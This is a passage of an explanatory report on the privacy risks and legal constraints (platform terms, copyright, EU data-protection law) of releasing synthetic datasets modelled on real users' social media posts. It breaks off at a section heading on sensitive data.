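# Privacy and legal risks of releasing synthetic datasets modelled on real users' social media posts

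## What synthetic social media datasets are and why people want to release them

A synthetic social media dataset is a collection of synthetic posts, which a language model has written to resemble the posts of real people. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers make these datasets mainly because they are often not allowed to publish the real posts they studied. A source post is a real post used to make a synthetic one, and a source user is the person who wrote the source post. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic posts match the real ones in style, topic, sentiment and other measurable features.

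Suppose a nurse writes on a public account, "third night shift in a row at the harbour clinic and the coffee machine is STILL broken 😭 #nurselife". A researcher pastes this into a language model with a few other posts about hospital work and asks for new ones in the same style. One result reads, "night four on the ward and now the vending machine has given up too 🙃 #nurselife". The new post copies no full sentence, but it keeps the occupation, the run of night shifts, the complaint about a machine, the lower-case typing and the hashtag. It drops the clinic, though another run might have kept it. Because the prompt included several people's posts, nobody can say afterwards exactly which detail came from whom.

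Some synthetic posts have no source users in this sense. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) presents ContentBench, a test set of invented commentary on academic papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the commentary to a set of instructions. The paper argues that synthetic data avoids the problems of user consent, platform terms and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is a fair argument for posts that imitate nobody in particular, but it does not apply to posts modelled on the writing of identifiable people, which are also called synthetic.

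### Why the real posts are hard to share

Most major platforms forbid researchers to publish the posts they have collected and let them share only identifiers, the numbers under which the platform stores each post (Tari and Iamnitchi, 2026, *Measuring Privacy vs. Fidelity in Synthetic Social Media Datasets*). In principle, a second team can send these numbers back to the platform and retrieve the texts, which is called hydration. In practice, few teams do. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites reviews in which only about 6.1% of published work made its data available or citable. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) examined 50 papers from seven political science journals that analysed the content of tweets. Sixty per cent shared neither identifiers nor text, and almost a quarter had posted the raw text, technically against Twitter's policy.

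Hydration depends on access to platform data, which has become harder to get. Twitter, now X, announced in 2023 that it would end free academic use of its API, the interface through which software requests data from a platform. The paid replacement cost 5,000 dollars a month, according to Küpfer. The EU's Digital Services Act has since pushed large platforms to open data programmes for researchers. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), which draws on 180 survey responses and 19 interviews, reports that even researchers who got access often found the interfaces clunky or the data they needed missing. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what users see on TikTok and Instagram with what their research interfaces return, and found that the researchers' version was partial, delayed and selectively filtered.

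Posts also disappear. According to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), tweets vanish quickly at first, then at about 0.6% a month once they are a month old, or roughly 7% a year. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) found that the text of the surviving tweets stays largely representative of the original collection. If that held everywhere, the loss would be only a minor problem.

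In May 2023, Küpfer tried to retrieve up to 10,000 tweets from each of 16 published datasets, and had the least success with the topics people most want to study. On average, 78% of tweets were still available for ordinary subjects, compared with 36% for datasets about disinformation, hate speech, violence or bots. One collection of violent tweets from around the 2020 US election had shrunk from 215,923 to 35,552. More than half of the missing tweets came from suspended accounts, and the rest from users who had deleted posts, locked their accounts or left. When Küpfer reran the original analysis on the remaining tweets, a key finding, that violent tweets targeted women more, no longer held.

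A synthetic copy made while the original posts were still available would not decay in this way, and Knöpfle, Haim and Breuer, in *Like, Share, Replicate?*, list synthetic data among their remedies for replication problems in social media research. But for *A Replication Report on "Political polarization of news media and influencers"* (2025), they tried to re-collect the 873 million tweets used in the original study and failed with both free and paid access, yet reproduced most of the results from intermediate and aggregate files that the original team had shared. Someone who only wants to check a published calculation may therefore need just tables of counts, not synthetic posts. Synthetic text may be worth its risks when a later team needs posts to read or process, for example to train a classifier or try a different method on the same material.

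### Six platforms, three models

*Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (Tari, Šereiva and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt so far to build such a dataset across several platforms. Its stated aim is to let researchers publish an accurate synthetic version of whatever they collected, without breaking the law or platform rules, and to let others rely on it much as they would on the real data. Tari, Khan and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to generate such datasets with ChatGPT in *Leveraging GPT for the Generation of Multi-Platform Social Media Datasets for Research*, and judged the results promising but in need of better fidelity.

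The 2025 study used two collections of real posts. One held Twitter, Facebook and Reddit posts about the 2022 US midterm elections. The other held TikTok, Instagram and YouTube posts by influencers registered with the Dutch media regulator. The study used only the text of the posts and left out who wrote each one, when, and in reply to whom.

It then generated posts in two ways. The new method used a topic model to group all the posts by subject, picked a topic at random, and drew example posts on it from all three platforms. The prompt asked for five new posts "similar in style, tone, and content, but not identical". The baseline, an older method, drew random examples from one platform at a time and told the model to stay true to their content and writing style. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all current in early 2025, wrote the posts. Both methods put real people's posts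 into the prompts of commercial models.

Some results from the one-platform-at-a-time method, as Tari and colleagues report them, give an idea of the fidelity reached:

| Measure | Real posts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags per tweet | 1.41 | 0.98 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Emojis per tweet | 0.39 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tweets with positive sentiment | 26.3% | 49.9% | 35.8% | 44.6% |
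| Tweets with negative sentiment | 38.3% | 23.3% | 36.0% | 33.4% |
| Links per YouTube description | 10.82 | 1.94 | 3.02 | 2.21 |

The synthetic text was too cheerful, and no model produced nearly as many links as real YouTube descriptions contain. Ukraine and Russia formed one of the five largest topics in the sample of real election posts used by the new method, but were not among the top five for any model. The team found that the models reproduced rarely mentioned people, places and organisations more faithfully than common ones. This would be worrying for privacy if the finding were reliable, but the team measured the absolute difference in the number of mentions, which tends to be small for names that occur only a few times.

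The number of close matches is more telling for anyone considering release. The team converted every post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted the synthetic posts whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some real post (identical vectors score 1). With topic-based prompts, the count never exceeded nine in comparisons against 999 real posts. With the older prompts and YouTube descriptions, it reached 52 for Claude, 92 for GPT-4o and 292 for Gemini, against 989 real descriptions. A high count indicates that the synthetic text resembles the real text well, but it may also mean that more of what real users wrote is exposed. Some of the YouTube matches may be boilerplate, since the average similarity over all pairs was also much higher there than elsewhere, and standard links and sponsor text reveal less than a personal remark would.

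Tari and colleagues concluded that the datasets generally had high fidelity, that neither prompting method was consistently better, and that some post-processing might still be necessary. Their study shows that off-the-shelf models can produce a fairly convincing synthetic dataset. They did not test whether the posts were useful for any particular research task, and they wrote that they had not addressed the privacy and legal concerns of releasing such data.

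### How a synthetic dataset can expose someone

The most obvious danger is re-identification, which means linking an unnamed record to the real person behind it. A colleague of the nurse might recognise the vending machine story. A stranger could search the platform for similar wording, or use authorship attribution, which means guessing the writer from style and content with a classifier trained on posts by known authors. When Tari and Iamnitchi tried this on Instagram posts, their classifier identified the right author for 81% of real posts and for 16.5% to 29.7% of synthetic ones, depending on the model and prompt.

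An adversary may also infer something a person never stated. Tari and Iamnitchi call this attribute disclosure and give home location and age as examples. The nurse did not announce a work schedule, but a few similar posts would reveal one. *Privacy in Public?* (Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya, 2023) describes a study that used the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers to predict sexual orientation with 88% accuracy and political party with 85%. Those predictions came from real records of behaviour, so they do not show how much of this information survives in rewritten text.

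In a membership inference attack, the adversary already knows the person, and perhaps the post, and tries to find out whether that person's posts were in the source data. This reveals little if the dataset is about the midterm elections. But if a researcher built the dataset from a forum for nurses with addiction problems, the fact that someone's posts were used is itself sensitive, even if no synthetic post resembles anything that person wrote.

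### The objection that the posts were public anyway

An obvious objection, which deserves a proper answer, is that the nurse's post was already public and a loose imitation can hardly do more harm than the original. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya describe, but do not accept, the general argument that social media is a deliberate effort to speak to the world and that its users are independent actors who accepted the platform's conditions. Tari and Iamnitchi do not accept it either.

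Public posts do not always stay public. When Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya rechecked samples of tweets they had collected on the 2020 US presidential election, only 54% were still accessible. Users had deleted about 22%, and about another 4% belonged to accounts that were now private or deactivated. They treat such withdrawals as an implied opt-out. Tari and Iamnitchi point out that a synthetic version can bring a deleted post back, which undermines the "right to be forgotten" that some legal systems grant.

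This argument conflicts with one of the reasons for making a synthetic copy, which is to preserve material that has disappeared. The problem is also harder to fix with synthetic posts than with real ones. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset of real Bluesky posts with names and other identifying details replaced, acknowledges that the users never explicitly consented, and its posts are removed on request. The publisher of a synthetic dataset may not know which records to remove. However, the argument applies only when a synthetic post is close enough to the original to count as its return, and by the similarity measure above, most are not. Posts also disappear for reasons other than a user's wish to be forgotten. About 20% of the tweets in those samples were gone because Twitter had suspended the account.

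Tari and Iamnitchi also answer that a synthetic post can lead an adversary to the author of the real post it was modelled on, with dire consequences in countries that punish online speech. But an adversary able to do this could usually search the platform directly, and Tari and Iamnitchi's own test assumes someone who holds many other posts from the same platform. The synthetic dataset may still help such a person by gathering in one place the posts that a researcher judged to be about protest or illness, and by preserving traces of posts that a search would no longer find. This answer is much weaker when the dataset is a broad sample of posts that are all still online.

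Another reply is that the posts were public, but that this does not settle whether reusing them is acceptable. People write for a particular audience. Lauterwasser and Nedzhvetskaya describe how online records keep what someone said but lose the circumstances, such as the fact that it was a joke to a friend when the account had three followers. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it came from. There is evidence that users think in a similar way. In *When research is the context*, Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak asked 1,212 American users of Reddit, Instagram and dating apps to rate scenarios in which others used their data. Consent was the most important factor on every platform.

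But it is hard to say what the relevant setting is. Gilbert and colleagues ask whether it is the platform, a community within it, or online space as a whole. Their respondents were also judging the use of their actual data, and might feel differently about text that a model had reworked beyond recognition. The reply is also an objection to collecting the posts in the first place. If moving words into a research setting without consent is wrong, the wrong happened at collection, and the synthetic dataset at most continues it.

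The objection is therefore strongest for posts still online from people like the Dutch influencers, who post for a living and want an audience, and weakest for sensitive posts that private people later took down.

Someone who wants to release a dataset has to work through several steps, in roughly this order. First, they check whether the platform's terms and copyright law allow the collection and sharing, and what data-protection law requires while they are using real posts. *PETLP* (2025), which proposes a privacy-by-design procedure for social media research, points out that EU law is the usual baseline even for researchers elsewhere, because global platforms inevitably carry posts by people in the EU. Next, they choose a method for generating the synthetic posts and test whether the results can be traced back to real users or reveal whose posts were used to produce them. If the tests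 go badly, or if the subject is too sensitive to rely on tests, they can generate the posts again under a mathematical privacy guarantee. Finally, they decide whether the finished dataset still counts as personal data, whether to publish it openly or control access, and who will handle complaints and removal requests after release.

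## Whether platform terms and copyright allow collection and sharing

Researchers who collect posts through a platform's API or research portal accept a contract that can forbid publication even where the law would allow it. Copyright is separate from this contract and usually belongs to the people who wrote the posts, so the platform's permission alone is not enough, and its refusal does not mean that anyone has infringed copyright.

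### What five platforms permit

X (2025) last updated its developer agreement on 17 October 2025 and supplements it with other documents, including its *Developer Policy*. Meta (2025) revised the terms of its Content Library, a searchable archive of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, on 8 December 2025. TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers who may apply, and UCSB DREAM Lab's *The TikTok API* includes undated notes on the contract. Reddit's main document is its Data API Terms, described here in their 2023 version. Bluesky runs on an open protocol and has no comparable research contract.

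| Platform | Who may collect posts | What they may pass on | Deleted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Developers whose use X has approved, through its API only | Mainly post and user identifiers | Delete stored copies, within 24 hours if X or the user asks |
| Meta Content Library | Approved researchers with a non-commercial purpose | "Research Outputs" only | Meta wipes stored data monthly on its own research platform |
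| TikTok research tools | An approved principal researcher and up to nine collaborators | Findings, but no raw data | Refresh every 15 days and delete whatever has gone |
| Reddit Data API | Registered developers, free of charge for non-commercial research | No general right to republish | Remove stored copies |
| Bluesky | Anyone, without an account | No access contract restricts it | The public stream announces deletions, but cannot enforce them elsewhere |

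X's policy documents set different limits on sharing data. The Developer Policy allows a developer to give each person up to 500 full posts a day by non-automated means, such as a spreadsheet. *Restricted Use Cases* sets the limit at 50,000 per recipient per day, and there X warns against making them public, for example on GitHub. It also allows academics to share unlimited identifiers, whereas the Developer Policy allows only as many as X has approved. The developer agreement incorporates both documents, so the cautious course is to follow whichever is stricter.

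Researchers given access to Meta's posts work on Meta's secure platform or in a data enclave called SOMAR. They cannot take the posts out and may export only what qualifies as a research output. According to Meta's *Data deletion*, the company erases query results and generated files from its platform on the first day of each month so that users' deletions take effect there too. Any file of synthetic posts left on the platform would also be erased. Meta exempts approved research on systemic risks in the EU from this monthly deletion.

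TikTok limits most approved projects to 100,000 videos or comments a day. Non-academic charities must work in a controlled computing environment, according to TikTok's *Research Tools*. The UCSB notes say that researchers may publish "derivative research outputs" that the service does not supply, provided they send TikTok a copy 30 days beforehand. This suggests that synthetic posts could be published, but the notes may be out of date. *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (Duong and Naidu, 2026) reports that a new company has run the American service under separate terms since 23 January 2026, so researchers need to read the version for their own country.

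Reddit's API is free for research but incomplete. In tests reported in *Reddit*, the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ found that the number of posts the API returned for the same search varied with the sorting order. In 2024, Reddit extended its ban on using deleted posts to companies that pay for its data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024).

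Users can object to the collection and sharing of their posts even when no contract forbids it, as happened on Bluesky. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, published a million Bluesky posts and withdrew them soon afterwards because users were angry. In 2025 Bluesky proposed letting users state whether they accept the use of their posts in generative AI and in bulk datasets, both of which a synthetic dataset could involve. These statements would have no legal force of their own, but Bluesky intended them as signals that decent collectors would respect.

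### Training a model on posts, or putting them in a prompt

On 4 June 2025, X added a ban on using its content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model" (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large*). X does not define the phrase, but a foundation model is ordinarily a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. Fine-tuning one on tweets to improve its synthetic tweets would therefore almost certainly breach the agreement, while training a small classifier from scratch probably would not. However, X's plain-language guide to its rules describes a much broader ban on using its data "to train ML models", with an exception for its own model, Grok. Read literally, that would stop a researcher from training an authorship classifier to check whether the synthetic posts are safe.

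Putting posts in a prompt may break X's developer agreement, even though it does not train the model. A researcher who sends tweets to GPT-4o gives them to OpenAI, and X forbids developers to give third parties access to its material unless the agreement expressly allows it. X makes no clear exception for model providers that process text on a researcher's behalf, though it seems reasonable to treat them as tools, much like cloud storage companies, rather than as the third parties X had in mind. That argument is weaker when the provider can use prompts to develop its own products, as Google reserves the right to do with text submitted to the unpaid version of its Gemini API. Running an open-weight model on a university's own computers avoids the problem.

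Sending posts from Meta's library to an outside model in a prompt would be a forbidden export, so the generation has to happen inside the secure environment with the models available there. Meta's *Secure computing platforms* notes that SOMAR provides machine learning models on request. *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok*, an early commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, says that TikTok's contract bars researchers from sharing data, which raises the same difficulty as X's. Reddit's 2023 terms grant no right to train a model on users' posts without the rights holders' permission, and they license developers only to copy and display posts in their own applications, which makes the licence poorly suited to putting posts in a prompt.

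### Whether a synthetic post is still platform content

X's rules on redistribution and deletion apply to "X Content", which it defines as posts, identifiers, profiles and other information supplied through its API, "and any copies and derivative works thereof". That definition could cover a synthetic post if, for example, a model turned a nurse's complaint on X about a coffee machine into one about a vending machine.

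The new post might be X Content because it copies from a real one, and it clearly would be if the model had repeated the sentence or most of it. X could also argue that the definition covers "information" received through the API, including the run of night shifts. But then a sentence in a journal article reporting that nurses complain about night shifts would also be X Content, which X can hardly intend, since it licenses approved analysis.

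The synthetic post might instead be a derivative work. The model was given the nurse's post and wrote a similar one, which most people would call derived. X also lets developers modify posts only to format them for display, and separately forbids them to create derivative works. If this reading is right, the breach happens when the model writes the post, before anyone publishes it. Release would also be difficult, because X requires recipients of its content to accept its terms of service, privacy policy, developer agreement and developer policy before they download anything, which an open repository cannot easily arrange. If the nurse deleted the original, the researcher would also have to find and remove the synthetic posts based on it.

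The argument that synthetic posts fall outside "X Content" starts from the meaning of "derivative work". In American copyright law, the term means a work that recasts or adapts an earlier one, and taking a topic, a mood or a habit of typing in lower case is not enough. The rest of the agreement supports this reading, because it uses broader wording where X wants to restrict more. For instance, it forbids developers to supply "X Content, or information derived from X Content" for surveillance. The second phrase would be unnecessary if X Content already included everything derived from a post.

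This last reading is the most convincing for a loose imitation of several people's posts, while the derivative reading better fits a close paraphrase of a single post. Synthetic posts that closely match real ones therefore carry contractual risk as well as privacy risk. Even a researcher who can show that the finished post is not derivative must also show that they were allowed to generate it. X permits only display and whatever analysis it has "explicitly approved", and treats the application's project description as binding. It is sensible to describe the generation and release of synthetic posts in that application, and to keep a copy of the approval.

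Meta's terms also leave room for dispute over whether a synthetic dataset counts as a research output, which they define as data that "represents the findings and results" of a study and may include tables, charts, code and statistics. Anything that qualifies is no longer Meta Data, and the researcher owns it. The list is not exhaustive, so one could argue that a synthetic dataset is the result of a study on generating synthetic data. However, Meta's examples all summarise posts, whereas a synthetic dataset substitutes for them. In guidance on a different dataset, Meta's *Policy guide* (2022) described outputs as "aggregated and de-identified", which a collection of individual posts is not. The export review is therefore likely to be difficult.

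### Who is bound, and the penalties

Approved researchers face the strictest terms. X may audit a developer's records, normally once a year, and may end the agreement for any reason. The developer must then delete all X material and, if X asks, prove it within ten business days. Developers must also cover X's costs if their misuse leads to a lawsuit. Meta caps most liability at one million dollars or the amount it has paid the institution, whichever is greater, but the cap does not cover breaches of its data-protection and confidentiality sections. Meta classes all data from the library as confidential, so publishing synthetic posts that turned out to be Meta Data could be an uncapped breach.

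Ordinary account holders have accepted the general terms of service. X's current version took effect on 9 October 2026, and under *Updates to our Terms of Service* (X, 2026), continued use counts as agreement. A machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* lists damages for people outside Europe of $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day in breach of the terms. A project that collects a few thousand examples is far below that threshold, though X can still suspend the account.

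Someone who scrapes public pages while logged out may never have agreed to the platform's terms, and American courts have often, though not always, given weight to this. A person who only downloads the finished dataset is in the strongest position, since a contract generally binds only those who made it. X tries to extend its rules by requiring redistributors to get each recipient's agreement, but if a redistributor fails to do so, the redistributor is in breach, not the recipient. Copyright and data-protection law still apply to the downloader.

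### How courts have treated scraping claims

Most of the important court decisions concern large-scale scraping by companies, and none concerns synthetic posts. They still show how far a platform can use contracts to control public text.

In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen, in the federal court for Northern California, rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. He held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram governed people's use of those services and did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so it does not protect logged-out scrapers from claims by every platform. X, for example, forbids anyone to access its services except through its published interfaces.

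Judge William Alsup of the same court went further in May 2024, when he dismissed X's suit against Bright Data. X has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, and Alsup reasoned that federal copyright law barred it from using state law to create what amounted to a private copyright system over text it did not own. In November 2024 he let X bring narrower claims, including that scraping had impaired its servers. If other courts adopted his reasoning, X would struggle to enforce its ban on derivative works against anyone who simply copied public posts. But a court might treat an approved researcher differently, because they made specific promises in return for access.

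X also lost its case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts on X for research, in March 2024. The court found that the losses X complained of came from what the group published, not from the scraping. X introduced its fixed damages later that year, and the Knight Institute (2024), which defends free speech, said this appeared to be a response to the decision.

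Platforms sometimes win claims against scrapers for breaking their terms. In 2022 a federal court in Northern California found that hiQ Labs had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. But hiQ had advertised on LinkedIn and paid workers who used fake accounts, so it would have been hard for it to claim that it had never seen the terms.

Reddit has brought the newer cases. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's crawlers had accessed the site more than 100,000 times since July 2024, according to TechBriefly's *X bans AI training on platform content* (2025). Reddit's claims include breach of contract, and the two sides then disputed whether a state or federal court should hear the case. Anthropic would benefit if the court applied the reasoning that defeated X.

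In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity, along with SerpApi and two other data companies. Reddit alleges that they collected its posts from Google's search results by getting round technical barriers. American copyright law can forbid this even when the person who put up the barrier does not own the text behind it. *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Reddit was still defending its claims in April 2026. If Reddit's argument succeeds, researchers who rely on search-engine scrapers will face legal risk even if they never visited Reddit.

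### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data from very large platforms, even if the company does not agree to share it. These are broadly platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Reddit did not qualify in August 2024, as the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) noted in a letter urging it to offer access anyway. Bluesky is far too small to qualify.

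For publicly accessible data, researchers can apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. They do not have to work at a university. For data that is not public, a researcher at a research organisation applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks similar conditions and can then require the platform to provide access. Researchers vetted this way must also make their results available free of charge. The detailed rules for vetted access came into force on 29 October 2025.

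Both routes cover only research into systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or into measures against those risks. A study of posts about the American midterms would be hard to justify under either route, but a study of how Dutch influencers affect teenagers might qualify.

A right to collect posts does not include a right to republish them. X's clause for Article 40 researchers forbids them to disclose the material, "including any derivatives thereof", outside the group named in their application, with exceptions for regulators and legal obligations. This wording is wider than X's ordinary definition and makes it harder to argue that a synthetic post is neither content nor derivative. Researchers could cite their legal duty to publish results freely, but that duty does not obviously extend to a synthetic dataset that stands in for the original data. Article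 40 researchers may therefore be in the weakest position to release a synthetic copy, even though they have the strongest right of access.

The European Commission has begun to enforce the Digital Services Act. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over burdensome procedures for researchers seeking data access. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers, and objected that X's terms barred even eligible researchers from scraping public data. Article 40 may therefore protect an eligible researcher who scrapes within its limits, though data-protection law, including the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on scraping, imposes separate duties.

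### Copyright in the posts

The writer of a post owns any copyright in it and gives the platform a broad licence. Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI* describes the user agreement that took effect on 1 July 2026, which lets Reddit adapt posts, use them to train AI and pass these rights to others. But a researcher receives only the rights Reddit chooses to pass on.

Many posts contain too little original expression for copyright to protect them. American law does not protect short phrases, facts or ideas. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even eleven words could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The phrasing of the nurse's post might just meet that test, but copyright would not protect the fact that a coffee machine is broken.

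A paraphrase infringes when it takes protected expression. American courts ask whether the two texts are substantially similar in their protected parts, and the Court of Justice ruled in a furniture design dispute in December 2025 that the original's creative elements must be recognisable in the copy. The vending machine post borrows only a situation and a style of complaint, so it is very unlikely to infringe. Retelling a long Reddit story scene by scene, with the same jokes in the same order, could infringe, and so could reproducing any passage word for word.

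Making the dataset also involves copying the source posts, however different the synthetic ones look. EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns or other information. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and contract terms to the contrary are unenforceable. This could matter for Meta's library, whose terms prohibit "any text and data mining" on the research tools. Article 4 covers everyone else, unless the rightsholder has suitably reserved the right to mine the work. For online material, that reservation must be machine-readable.

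It is uncertain whether these exceptions cover prompting a model for imitations. Analysing posts to learn how people write looks like mining, but the immediate purpose is to produce more text. In Germany, a Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that LAION, a non-profit organisation, was allowed to copy a photograph while assembling an AI training dataset, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. But LAION published only links to images, much as a researcher publishes tweet identifiers. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and reproduced them on request, and that the mining exception did not excuse this. Neither exception gives a right to publish protected text, so a synthetic dataset has to be free of it.

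In the United States, courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two judges in Northern California ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, although the judge in the Anthropic case refused to excuse the company's library of pirated copies. Both rejected the argument that authors had lost fees for licensing their books as training data. A non-commercial researcher who puts a few short public posts into a prompt would seem to have an easier case. That case is weaker if a synthetic post is close enough to the original to replace it, because its purpose is then no longer very different from the original's.

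### The model provider's terms

The company whose model wrote the posts also sets conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers whatever rights they have in the output, and Google claims no ownership of it. But all three forbid customers to use their services or outputs to develop competing models, though the wording varies. Publishing synthetic posts for social science does not break this rule, but the company is likely to object if the dataset's stated purpose is to train general-purpose language models.

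Open-weight models tend to have less restrictive terms on the use of their output. DeepSeek's licence for R1, one of the models that Tari and Iamnitchi used for their Instagram posts, allows people to train other models on R1's output. Meta's licence for Llama 4 also expressly permits synthetic data generation, according to ConductAtlas, though anyone who trains and distributes a new model with Llama's output must put "Llama" at the start of its name.

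If a synthetic post reproduces part of a real one, the nurse still owns that part, because OpenAI cannot assign rights it never had to the researcher. The rest may have no owner in the United States, where the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not, by itself, make someone the author of the output. The researcher may therefore have little copyright to license, and may need a separate agreement with recipients to impose any conditions on the dataset's use.

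## Data-protection duties when real posts are the source

Data-protection law applies to a synthetic dataset project from the moment someone collects the real posts. The main EU law, the GDPR, covers personal data, which means any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. A post with no name on it usually qualifies, because anyone can find the account it came from by searching for its text.

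Making the finished dataset anonymous does not cancel these duties. Under *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, producing anonymous data is a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. The team must tell people that it is producing anonymous data, and record how it did so and how it tested the result. It must not call the dataset "anonymous" if people are still identifiable. If generating the dataset is part of the same activity as collecting the posts and serves the same purpose, the EDPB presumes that one legal basis covers both.

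Two more drafts, both from the EDPB, deal with the source posts. *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026) explains the GDPR's special rules for research. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) covers the collection of web data to train generative models. The EDPB took comments on the research draft until 25 June and on the scraping draft until 30 October. It had published no final version of either by early December 2026, so details may change.

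The EDPB's scraping draft covers only private entities, and only training, including fine-tuning. It does not directly address public universities or people who only put posts in a prompt, though most of its reasoning concerns parts of the GDPR that bind them too. The EDPB advises developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and to replace real data with synthetic data afterwards where feasible. This is a good argument for publishing synthetic datasets, because later teams may not need to scrape the same people again. But making the dataset still requires real posts, and the EDPB offers no exemption for using them.

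Suppose a team at a public university in Finland studies how nurses talk about their own addictions. It finds a support forum that anyone can read without an account, where about 4,000 members have posted under nicknames over the past three years. The team wants to prompt a language model with these posts and publish the output.

### Who is responsible, and whether the project is research

The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to use the personal data, and it carries most of the legal duties. In this kind of research, the controller is normally the university, not the individual researchers. If a second university helps write the study protocol, the two are probably joint controllers. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, merely agreeing to follow an existing protocol does not automatically make a university a joint controller. A team that downloads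 posts someone else has scraped becomes the controller for its own use of them and needs its own legal basis.

The GDPR treats research more leniently than most other activities. A researcher may reuse data collected for another purpose without showing that the two purposes are compatible, and may keep it for longer. The EDPB proposes six factors for deciding what counts as research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable and transparent results, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project qualifies if it meets all six factors; otherwise, it has to justify being treated as research. The forum team should qualify if it has a research plan, ethical approval and qualified staff, and publishes its findings. Preparatory work such as sorting and anonymising data can also qualify, which helps a team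 whose main product is a dataset for others.

Meta objected in its consultation response that the six factors are not in the legislation and partly contradict it, because the GDPR's preamble calls for a broad reading that includes privately funded research. The criticism has some merit, but the EDPB accepts commercial research and does not automatically exclude research that lacks one of the factors.

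EU lawmakers may settle what counts as scientific research. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would give the GDPR its first definition of the term (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* of 27 November 2026, ahead of negotiations between the EU institutions, Science Europe asked for wording that recognises reproducibility research, one of the uses for a synthetic dataset.

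### Finding a legal basis

The GDPR allows the use of personal data only on one of six legal bases. Consent is the most familiar, but a team would need it from every user whose posts it used. Publishing something online is not consent to scraping, as the EDPB points out, and neither is a website's failure to block scrapers.

A public university will more often rely on a task in the public interest as its legal basis. A national or EU law must give the researchers that task or authorise the work. The EDPB lists Finland's Data Protection Act, France's research code and Swedish higher education law as examples. Private bodies can also use this basis if the law covers them. The Finnish act requires the processing to be necessary for the research and proportionate to the public interest it serves, so the team should record why it needs these posts and why it needs this many.

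Private institutes usually rely on legitimate interest, which public authorities may not use for their own tasks. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this basis became final on 10 November 2026 and set out three conditions, all of which a controller must meet and document before it starts:

1. The controller, or someone else, has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Scientific research can be one, whether or not it is commercial.
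2. The controller needs the personal data. If a less intrusive method would work just as well, this basis is not available.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

If a private institute ran the forum study, the second condition would require it to explain why it could not use invented posts not modelled on any real person, or simple tables of counts. Invented posts might be enough to test software, but they would be a poor substitute in a study of how nurses describe a relapse, because they would show only a model's version of how nurses write.

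The third condition is harder to meet. The EDPB lets researchers give "significant weight" to the social value of research, and gives the example of a private institute that lawfully collects public social media posts to study a dialect. But posts on an addiction forum are far more sensitive than posts collected to study a dialect. Users' reasonable expectations also matter. In its scraping draft, the EDPB contrasts a platform that tells users others may scrape their content with one that uses technical barriers and forbids AI development. Users of the second platform cannot reasonably expect a developer to take their posts.

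An institute that fails the balancing test can add safeguards and repeat the test. These safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so a compulsory risk assessment does not count. Letting users opt out before collection counts. Anonymising the posts immediately and deleting the originals can also count, but deleting them early makes it harder to test the synthetic posts for leaks.

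### Health, politics and other sensitive facts

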